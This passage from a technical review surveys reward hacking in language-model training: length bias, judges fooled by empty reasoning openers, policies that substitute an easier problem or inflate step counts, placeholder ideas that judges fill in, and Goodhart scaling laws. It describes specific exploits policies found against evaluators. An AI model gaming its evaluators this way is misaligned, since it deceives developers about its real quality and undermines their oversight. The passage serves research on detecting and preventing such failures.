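The experiment shows that, by this measure, the learned reward models achieved little more than a simple length formula could, but not that the trained policies were merely verbose.

The same study contains an example of underdetermination, in which two reward models had nearly the same accuracy but one depended on length far more than the other. The ordinary WebGPT reward model was 61.5% accurate, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. A version trained with data augmentation was 62.5% accurate, with a correlation of 0.35.

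Later reward models' scores still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between score and length for an 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. This figure can't be compared with the earlier ones, which came from other datasets and a different measure of correlation. Some of the correlation may not be error, since a longer answer can be better because it contains more.

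Length bias is hard to remove. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in preference data, but raters sometimes have good reason to want them. The paper cites experiments in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer. It mainly argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others.

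Rubrics can produce the same growth in length without any preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a set of rubrics in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but were no more likely to satisfy the criteria that require something to be absent. A judge could apply such a rubric correctly every time and still push the policy towards longer answers.

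The direction of length bias depends on the training target. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, while those trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short. Short summaries probably score higher on consistency because they make fewer claims that could be false.

Other surface features can bias reward models as length does. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as sources of bias. Revel and colleagues found that eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than other text after they adjusted for 18 other features, while harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text. The reward model had thus learned to favor harmlessness, as its developers intended, but also eloquence, which they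 did not intend. When the researchers rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the model's rankings matched the raters' choices less often.

### Translations that fit any source

A shortcut such as length is at least somewhat related to quality. BLEURT, a learned metric for machine translation, had a stranger fault. It gives a translation a single score by comparing it with a human reference, and its developers trained it to predict human ratings.

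*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) tested such a metric as a training objective. Its method, minimum risk training, samples several translations of a sentence and shifts probability towards those that score well. Training with BLEURT as the score produced fixed sentences that scored highly regardless of the source text.

Ordinary tests of the metric would seldom reveal this fault, because real translation systems rarely produce such sentences. The fault is easy to notice once a translator gives the same sentence for every source. A policy that writes answers twice as long as necessary is harder to recognise as a failure, and the evaluator's error on any one answer may be much smaller.

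### Empty answers that judges accept

Language-model judges can also have universal answers, which they accept whatever the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found such answers when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and produced only generic phrases that would normally introduce a solution, and the judge marked them correct.

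The researchers then tested ten responses with no content on five sets of reasoning questions. Six were reasoning openers, in several languages, and four were blank or only punctuation. None answers the question, so every approval is a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false positive rate over all ten responses and its highest rate for any one response on any question set. It also gives the judge's agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

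| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not given |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not given |

The averages combine openers and punctuation, which some judges approve at very different rates. On grade-school arithmetic questions, GPT-4o approved one English opener 53.6% of the time and a lone comma 0.3%. Qwen2.5 72B approved each of the ten responses at least 77% of the time on the same questions.

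Qwen2.5 72B's verdicts matched people's more closely than Qwen2.5 7B's did, yet it approved empty answers about five times as often. This error rate did not change steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 family. It was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge's verdicts had little relation to anyone else's, rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about newer judges. The lack of a steady trend is a good reason to measure each judge instead of inferring its reliability from its size.

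Making the judge reason first did not reliably reduce false positives. When the researchers asked judges to think step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B model's rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the judge's input worked much better in mathematics. When the 72B judge was given only the response and the reference answer, its average rate on grade-school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. A judge that is given the question may work out the answer itself and then credit the response with it. That would also help explain why some larger judges did worse, since they can solve more of the questions. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. On a broader set of reasoning questions, removing the question reduced the rate only from 62.3%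 to 50.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also retrained a judge on 160,000 graded responses from earlier work plus 20,000 responses cut down to their first sentence and labelled incorrect. The 7-billion-parameter version approved empty answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst, and the 32-billion-parameter version approved them 0.8% of the time on average and 5.4% at worst. Agreement with people stayed high, at 0.90 for the smaller judge and 0.87 for the larger one.

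The added examples explain only part of the improvement. An earlier 7B judge, trained on the original 160,000 responses without them, already had an average approval rate of 1.1%, although its worst case was 11.5%. The new training data excluded the ten test responses, so the improvement was not simple memorisation. Still, ten fixed responses are a narrow test compared with what a policy can try over thousands of updates. Even with a 2.9% approval rate, training could reinforce such responses on questions the policy can't otherwise answer.

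### A substituted problem and a miscounted step

Other judges have failed in ways that depend on how the reward combines their verdicts. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built process reward models, which assess each step of a solution as well as the final answer. To label the steps without an answer key, they had a language model check every solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on each step. They then fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judges on those labels and used the judges to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics with GRPO.

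In the first version, the policy attempted the assigned problem, then added a different problem it could solve, along with the solution. The judge assessed the added solution instead and approved it. With the two judges that checked individual steps, training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Checking in more detail didn't help because the judges were checking the solution to the added problem. A judge that gave only a final verdict also collapsed, at about step 400. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to any response with more than one final answer or with text after the answer.

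The second failure, step inflation, arose when they included step-level marks in the reward:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (final verdict, 0 or 1).

A failed solution with ten steps, seven of them correct, earns 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If the policy adds 20 correct steps by splitting up some simple arithmetic, 27 of 30 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.36, though the solution is no closer to being right. In one case from the experiment, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later.

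A different formula caused the opposite problem, step reduction. It divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, so each step of a ten-step solution could earn at most a tenth of the reward available to a one-step solution. The policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

The judge erred in the substituted-problem example, but in the inflation example every verdict can be right, and the fault lies in a formula that people wrote. Step reduction involved both kinds of fault, because the formula favoured single steps and the judge usually approved the first part of a step. The two also combined in another version of the reward, which was meant to reinforce only steps that the judge marked correct in successful solutions and to discourage only those it marked incorrect in failed ones. As solutions grew longer, the judge missed more of the errors, so the reward lost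 most of its ability to tell good steps from bad.

The best judge was good enough to train on once the researchers added format rules that excluded a few kinds of response it assessed badly. The policy trained on its final verdicts averaged 47.4% across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on an answer key.

### A judge that supplied the missing idea

In mathematics, researchers can later check a model against known answers. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, a task without such answers. They turned each of a set of papers accepted at a major machine-learning conference into a question that left out the paper's solution. The model proposed an idea, and a judge compared it with the paper's abstract. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

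The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs, or passes through the data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The policy earned this reward without improving its ideas, by producing placeholders, short phrases that marked where an idea should go. The judge was given both the question and the abstract. As it reasoned, it filled in the missing idea, compared its own text with the abstract, and found a match.

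The sudden rise is consistent with how GRPO uses a reward of 0 or 1. If every output for a question scores 0, each score equals the group average and nothing changes. Suppose one output in a group of 16 is a placeholder that scores 1. The average is then 1/16, so the placeholder is 15/16 above it and every other output is 1/16 below. Training makes the placeholder more likely and the genuine attempts less likely, so later groups contain more placeholders.

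Salimi and colleagues found the problem by reading outputs that had earned full reward. They redesigned the judge as a discussion between two analysts, with an evaluator making the final decision, and told the analysts not to invent an idea when the policy had supplied only a placeholder. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, precision (the share of the judge's approvals that the experts also approved) rose from 0.85 for the original judge to 1.00 for the redesigned one.

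A perfect result on 177 examples is limited evidence that the judge is reliable. The researchers tried more than fifty sets of instructions and tested each change on the same examples, so the winning design may be partly fitted to that sample. False positives can also occur only among the examples the judge approves. If the final judge approved 60 of the 177, for instance, and 5% of its approvals were wrong in the long run, it would still make no false positives in the test about one time in twenty. And the examples came from earlier training runs, so they could not include exploits that only a policy trained against the new judge would find.

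### Critiques that repeat themselves

A judge can itself be the model in training, as well as the source of the reward. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two answers, write a critique of each and name the better one. Rewarding only the final choice had a weakness, because a model choosing between two options can be right by luck or for a bad reason.

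They found this to be common. On a set of human preferences, about 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with critiques that didn't match the human one. These figures probably include some sound critiques, because a model can make a valid point that the human critic didn't mention. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether the critiques matched, and was about 92% accurate in a check on 49 examples.

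The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human ones, and used another language model to measure the similarity. At first they used recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The models learned to write far too many critiques. If a human makes two points and a model lists 20 that include both, its recall is perfect even if the other 18 are worthless.

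They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision. Precision here is the share of the model's points that match the human's, so in the example it is 2/20, or 0.1, and F1 is only 0.18. But after enough training, the models began to repeat identical critiques. The similarity reward rose while the reward for choosing the better answer fell. The measuring model may have counted each repeat separately. If so, a critique that stated one matching point eight times and included two points that didn't match would have a precision of 0.8 instead of one in three. The researchers responded by instructing the measuring model to check for repetition first.

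People had written a rule that allowed the first exploit. Fixing that rule exposed a second exploit, which probably depended on how a learned judge applied the new rule.

### What an explanation is worth

A judge that writes out its reasoning is easier to inspect and adjust than a reward model that returns only a number. If a reward model gives an empty answer a score of 3.1, the score doesn't show why. If a judge fills in a placeholder with an idea the policy never wrote, that idea appears in the judge's reasoning, and a person can catch the mistake by comparing the reasoning with the policy's output. Developers can also change a judge's instructions in minutes, without retraining it.

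Those explanations help only if someone reads them, and training produces too many to read them all. The critique study also shows that a correct verdict can come with a bad explanation. In the placeholder case, the judge could give a sensible explanation for an unsound verdict by accurately describing a match between the abstract and an idea that the policy never proposed.

Judges and single-number reward models can both give an output too much credit for surface features, but judges have a further weakness because they write their assessments one token at a time. The output being assessed is part of the prompt that the judge continues from, so it can change which problem the judge considers or lead the judge to complete the work itself. A reward model that returns one number writes no intermediate text in which this could happen.

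Limiting what the judge sees can prevent some of these shortcuts, as removing the question did in arithmetic. For most open-ended work, though, it also removes information the judge needs. A judge needs the question to decide whether an answer is relevant, and a judge of image captions needs the picture or a trusted description of it. But a capable judge can also use this material to fill in what the output left out.

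## How true quality falls as optimisation continues

Even an evaluator that relies on no shortcuts overrates the outputs it selects if its scores contain random error. Suppose each output's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, quality and error contribute equally to the score, so an output that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.

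Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. When quality and error are independent, normal and average zero,

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The multiplier is always positive, so harder selection always raises average quality, even with random error of this kind. In the example, best-of-100 picks outputs with an average score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. Best-of-1,000 raises these to 4.58 and 2.29. With a perfect evaluator, average quality would have been 2.51 and 3.24. The error makes selection less effective and makes the score overestimate quality.

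Quality falls only if the evaluator's errors depend on the kind of output it is scoring. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. An evaluator that has learned to reward length without limit may rank every answer in its training data correctly and still give its highest score to a 2,000-word reply to a yes-or-no question. This error appears only under distribution shift, when the policy starts producing answers unlike those the evaluator was trained on.

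Both effects are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call the effect of random error regressional Goodhart and the failure outside the training data extremal Goodhart.

### The gold-reward experiment

Using people to measure the fall in quality is expensive, because it takes many new judgements at every stage of optimisation. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model. It scored pairs of answers to a broad range of written instructions, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as the preferred one. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing.

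They then fitted smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO with no KL penalty. Neither method used the gold model's scores, so those scores could serve as a measure of true quality throughout.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Continuing past that peak is called overoptimisation. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. The curves then fit two simple formulas:

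- best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are positive and are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a is how much quality each unit of distance adds at first, and b is how fast that benefit disappears. Gao and colleagues suggest that random error mostly lowers a, while failures outside the training data mostly account for b.

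The researchers chose these formulas empirically, by trying several forms and keeping those that fitted best. They selected the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula must be wrong near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

### A best-of-n example

For best-of-n, the number of samples determines the KL divergence:

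KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using the natural logarithm. Take an invented evaluator with a = 1 and b = 0.25, so that gold reward is d(1 − 0.25d).

| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, with a value of a²/4b, or 1. (A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) By d = 4, the chosen outputs are no better than a random sample from the starting policy.

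The peak is broad. Any n from 17 to about 2,800 gives at least 90% of the maximum, so a developer using best-of-n doesn't need to choose n precisely. Ten samples give 83% of the maximum.

Overshooting the peak is easier with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats once n is large, but in PPO without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the training time roughly doubles d. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak comes where log d = a/b − 1, so its position is very sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a height of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its height to 1.79.

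However, the two methods' distances are not comparable. PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain, and also went further before overoptimising. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak gold reward. A policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward. A safe KL limit found for one training method therefore doesn't carry over to another.

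### What postpones the peak

Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant as the proxies grew while b fell smoothly, so true quality peaked later and at a higher level. This result qualifies Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that larger reward models still disagreed about which outputs were best. A larger evaluator can withstand more optimisation before true quality falls, but it can still have errors that further optimisation will exploit.

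More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve it. The researchers also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on. All the proxies in this experiment learned from the same noiseless labels, so held-out loss may not identify the safer evaluator when training data or pretrained models differ.

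A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but it did not overoptimise sooner. Both reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for policies that, unlike theirs, can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

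The experiment also can't measure the harm done when human raters prefer wrong answers, which is one of the main problems with human feedback. The gold model defines quality, so it is never mistaken. In one of the paper's examples, it scored a wrong answer above the right one. Asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy produced the right answer, "A sponge", which best-of-10 selected and the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 selected one about potholes, which scored 0.55.

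Developers can also refit the proxy to new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same after each refit and that the distances covered in each stage add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run of total distance d into k equal stages adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward. The estimate can hold only for small k, because the predicted gain grows without limit as k increases. The estimate also leaves a unchanged, so on Gao and colleagues' interpretation, refitting does not address random error.

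### When a small drift permits a huge score

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy where the evaluator is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Very large errors are still rare, but the reward the policy gains by producing them more often can exceed the penalty for doing so.

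The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference policy but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose a share 1/t³ of the reference policy's outputs score above t. Each row of this table describes a policy that produces such outputs more often, which raises its average score by at least 10 points.

| Score exceeded (t) | Share of reference outputs | Share of new policy's outputs | KL (nats) |
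|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million trillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

The policy gets the same gain with almost no divergence by choosing ever rarer outputs with ever higher scores. This doesn't work under a light tail. If the share of outputs scoring above t were e^(−t), the same construction would require nearly 10 nats of divergence, however extreme the outputs.

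The argument requires the reference policy's scores to be heavy-tailed with a finite average, but it doesn't require errors to be independent of quality. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the reference policy must have almost the same average quality. Training could then produce an enormous reward without improving quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although in the limit training loses its benefit rather than making outputs worse.

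The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow. A language model with a limited output length also has finitely many possible outputs, so its scores have a maximum and can only approximate a heavy tail. Bounding the reward removes the strict form of the problem, but can create another problem if the true stakes are unbounded, as with an agent trading stocks.

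To see whether real evaluators have heavy tails, the researchers tested two public reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best one for 1% of outputs would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03. Neither test suggests that these models have heavy-tailed errors, though the samples contain little information about the extreme tail and the search covered a tiny part of the possible outputs.

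### Falling quality without heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the best policy grow without bound. Their measurements of public reward models suggested light tails, yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the public ones.

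An example from their paper shows how much it matters whether the evaluator's errors are independent of true quality. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores outputs perfectly if their quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

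Now keep only outputs that score above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 1, their average quality is about 0.74. With a cutoff of 3, it is only about 0.34. Truly excellent outputs are so rare that mediocre outputs with lucky errors vastly outnumber them among the highest scores. At extreme cutoffs the average creeps up towards 1, since outputs near the top of the mediocre range need slightly less luck. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the conclusion that quality stops growing holds either way.)

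When an evaluator accepts empty answers, its error depends on output quality to an extreme degree. It overrates the worst outputs the most, so selecting for overrated outputs directly selects against quality.

### Error size and the strength of the penalty

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference policy's outputs to calculate how much quality is lost by optimising against an imperfect evaluator. The calculation is for a policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective, and it compares the best policy under the true reward with the best policy under the proxy. The proxy's best policy takes each output's probability under the true reward's best policy, multiplies it by e^(error/β), and then normalises, where error is the proxy reward minus the true reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Halving β squares this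 factor.

From this they derive an upper bound on the lost quality. For bounded rewards, the loss is at most

C × (standard deviation of true reward) × (root mean squared error of the proxy),

where C depends on β, and the errors and true rewards are those of the reference policy's outputs. The bound supports the intuition that accurate evaluators and strong penalties limit the damage, but a small average error is weak protection when β is small.

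Suppose the evaluator overrates one output in 1,000 by 3 points and scores all the others equally and correctly. Its root mean squared error is about 0.09. The best policy produces the overrated output about 2% of the time when β is 1, and 96% of the time when β is 0.3. The mean squared error is the same in both cases, so C must account for the entire difference.

The analysis of reward hacking assumes that proxies are unbiased on average across the reward models one might train. The formula for the loss and the bound hold without this assumption for any bounded error, but the further result that averaging many reward models recovers the true reward depends on it. A preference for long or agreeable answers would remain in the average, however many models one trained, if the raters or every model fitted to their choices shared it.

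They also compared training methods on summarisation and safety tasks, using policies of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-n came close to the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over training settings. This agrees with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The comparison measured how efficiently each method raises the evaluator's score, so it doesn't show which method gives better outputs when the evaluator is wrong.

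### How far the comparisons allow a policy to move

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

The formula comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality, and the pairs to compare are chosen in advance without knowledge of that quality. A limited KL budget caps the gain because the policy can't concentrate enough on the best responses. A limited number of comparisons also caps it, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about the rest, so no policy can do better on average than the best response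 among those compared.

The KL budget K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. A budget smaller than log M leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the policy move further than the comparisons can guide it. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. The theory's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of two in the log M term, so the rule describes how the budget should grow but can't give its exact value.

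The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from data. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take a trillion.

The researchers tested how the highest gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fitted the proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then selected from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, the proposed formula, the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward. Log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. The data rule out growth close to proportional to M, but for this proxy they barely distinguish the proposed formula from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. The proposed formula had a statistically clear advantage for the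 two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

These tests mostly concern the height of the peak, so the advice about where to set the KL budget depends more on the theory. The experiments also used only selection and reweighting of existing responses, with no policy training or human labels.

Under the formula, true quality levels off, but Gao and colleagues measured a fall. In the theoretical construction, the proxy score of each response is the best possible estimate of its quality given the comparisons. The average score of the responses a policy selects then equals their average true quality, so further optimisation may stop raising true quality but never lowers it. True quality can fall only if the evaluator's estimates are worse than its data allow, for example because it extrapolates a pattern far beyond the outputs it was trained on.

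### What early stopping and KL limits achieve

Stopping training when true quality peaks keeps the gains and avoids the later losses. The peak is hard to find because the proxy reward is still rising there. The evaluator's scores on new prompts don't help either, since the policy has become better at satisfying the evaluator on those prompts too. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert uses this to distinguish overoptimisation from overfitting, in which performance on new examples of the same task gets worse.

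To check whether a policy was exploiting its reward model, Anthropic researchers split their preference data in half, fitted a 52-billion-parameter reward model to each half, and trained the policy against only one of them. When the two models' scores diverge, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the model it was trained against. This check costs less than repeated human evaluation, but it can't detect errors that both models share, such as a preference for confident wrong answers learned from the raters.

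A KL penalty is a less direct way of stopping early, because it makes training settle at a shorter distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whether or not a penalty was used. At any given distance, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two was larger. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

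The effect of a KL penalty or limit also depends on what the reference policy already produces, because KL divergence measures how unusual an output was for that policy, not how bad it is. If the reference policy produces one kind of bad answer 10% of the time, producing only that kind gives a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. For a kind it produces 0.1% of the time, the figure is 6.9 nats. A limit of 2.5 nats would therefore allow the first kind to make up all outputs and the second to make up about 46%. Flattery and padding are already common in many models' outputs, so a KL limit offers little protection against them.

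A common failure can require little KL divergence from the original model, as an experiment with a hand-written reward illustrates. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using a formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The model's responses grew until they filled the 256-token limit, and most were cut off before the required answer. The share without a properly formatted answer rose from 10% to 89%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, despite a KL penalty. A change of that size in how often answers are missing can require as little as about 1.7 nats of divergence. The reward involved no learned evaluator, so the experiment is relevant only to the KL penalty.

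Limiting KL divergence also differs from early stopping in that optimisation can continue at the limit. Kwa and colleagues argue that a policy held at a fixed divergence can still raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, and may give up ordinary quality to stay within the limit. Their argument comes from a toy model rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to stop training once a policy has reached its limit and quality is no longer improving.

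### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model or any sampling from the policy. Reversing the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives every policy an implied reward,

r = β · log(policy probability / reference probability),

apart from a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly.

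Overoptimisation also occurs with methods such as DPO, which have no separate evaluator to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell.

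With weak penalties, most policies did best after about a quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as they continued to drift. The smallest models declined most. IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with one that targets a fixed margin between the two answers, was less prone to this decline, and the largest model trained with it showed little or none.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

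The cause differs from that in ordinary RLHF, where the policy produces new outputs and training reinforces the evaluator's mistakes about them. DPO's loss depends only on how the recorded answers' probabilities change relative to one another. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at first, and the data contains one comparison, in which the first answer beat the second. These two policies have exactly the same loss:

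- 60% for the first answer, 0.6% for the second and 39.4% for the third
- 1% for the first answer, 0.01% for the second and 98.99% for the third

The first answer is 100 times as likely as the second in both, and the loss does not depend on the third. Real prompts have far more possible answers than any dataset contains, so training can shift probability to answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a small artificial task with a single recorded comparison, where both recorded answers became less likely during training while some unseen answers became much more likely.

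Removing the separate evaluator also removes a possible warning sign of overoptimisation. Within each model size, neither a policy's training loss nor the accuracy with which its implied reward ranked recorded pairs was clearly related to the quality of its summaries. A version of DPO that discouraged long answers still overoptimised, perhaps more severely. The quality measure was GPT-4's preference, which may be biased towards length, but such a bias would not easily explain why win rates rose and then fell.

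## How unstable training magnifies evaluator errors

How much harm an evaluator's error does depends partly on how strongly training responds to it. An error of a thousandth of a point may have no visible effect under one training method but steer the whole run under another. Most of the evidence comes from image generators, whose failures are easy to see.

### Tiny score differences and full-sized updates

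The last step in GRPO's advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If an evaluator gives four images 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the scores are 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 instead, the advantages are the same. The differences in the second group may be noise, but training responds to them as strongly as to those in the first, which probably reflect real differences in quality.

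This happens because the division cancels the scale of the scores. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two outputs per group, the advantages depend only on which output scores higher, so a gap of 0.0005 has the same effect as a gap of 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out the case of eight outputs, with seven tied and one a single step higher. The higher output gets an advantage of about 2.5 however small the step is, the same as if it were the only success among eight. Developers can add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages of the second four images by only 8%.

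*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it accounts for 1% of the variance in scores on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 80% on a prompt where that standard deviation is only 0.005. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores makes the advantages equally large on both prompts. Without this division, they would be about nine times smaller on the second. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the estimated update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of its scores.

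As with best-of-n selection, random noise alone doesn't explain reward hacking, but a small, consistent bias can. If the evaluator scores saturated colours 0.001 higher and the images in a group are otherwise equally good, training treats saturation as the entire difference between the best image and the worst. This probably happens more often late in training, when the policy no longer produces obviously bad images. Dividing by the spread of scores also weakens the KL penalty. For a given spread, the division has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by that spread, so the penalty is 300 times weaker for the second four images than for the first.

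A similar failure occurs in language-model agents that take many steps and rarely succeed. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that received a small extra reward for prediction. When every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same success reward, so the extra reward determines the whole update. Removing the division by the standard deviation was enough to make training benign instead of catastrophic.

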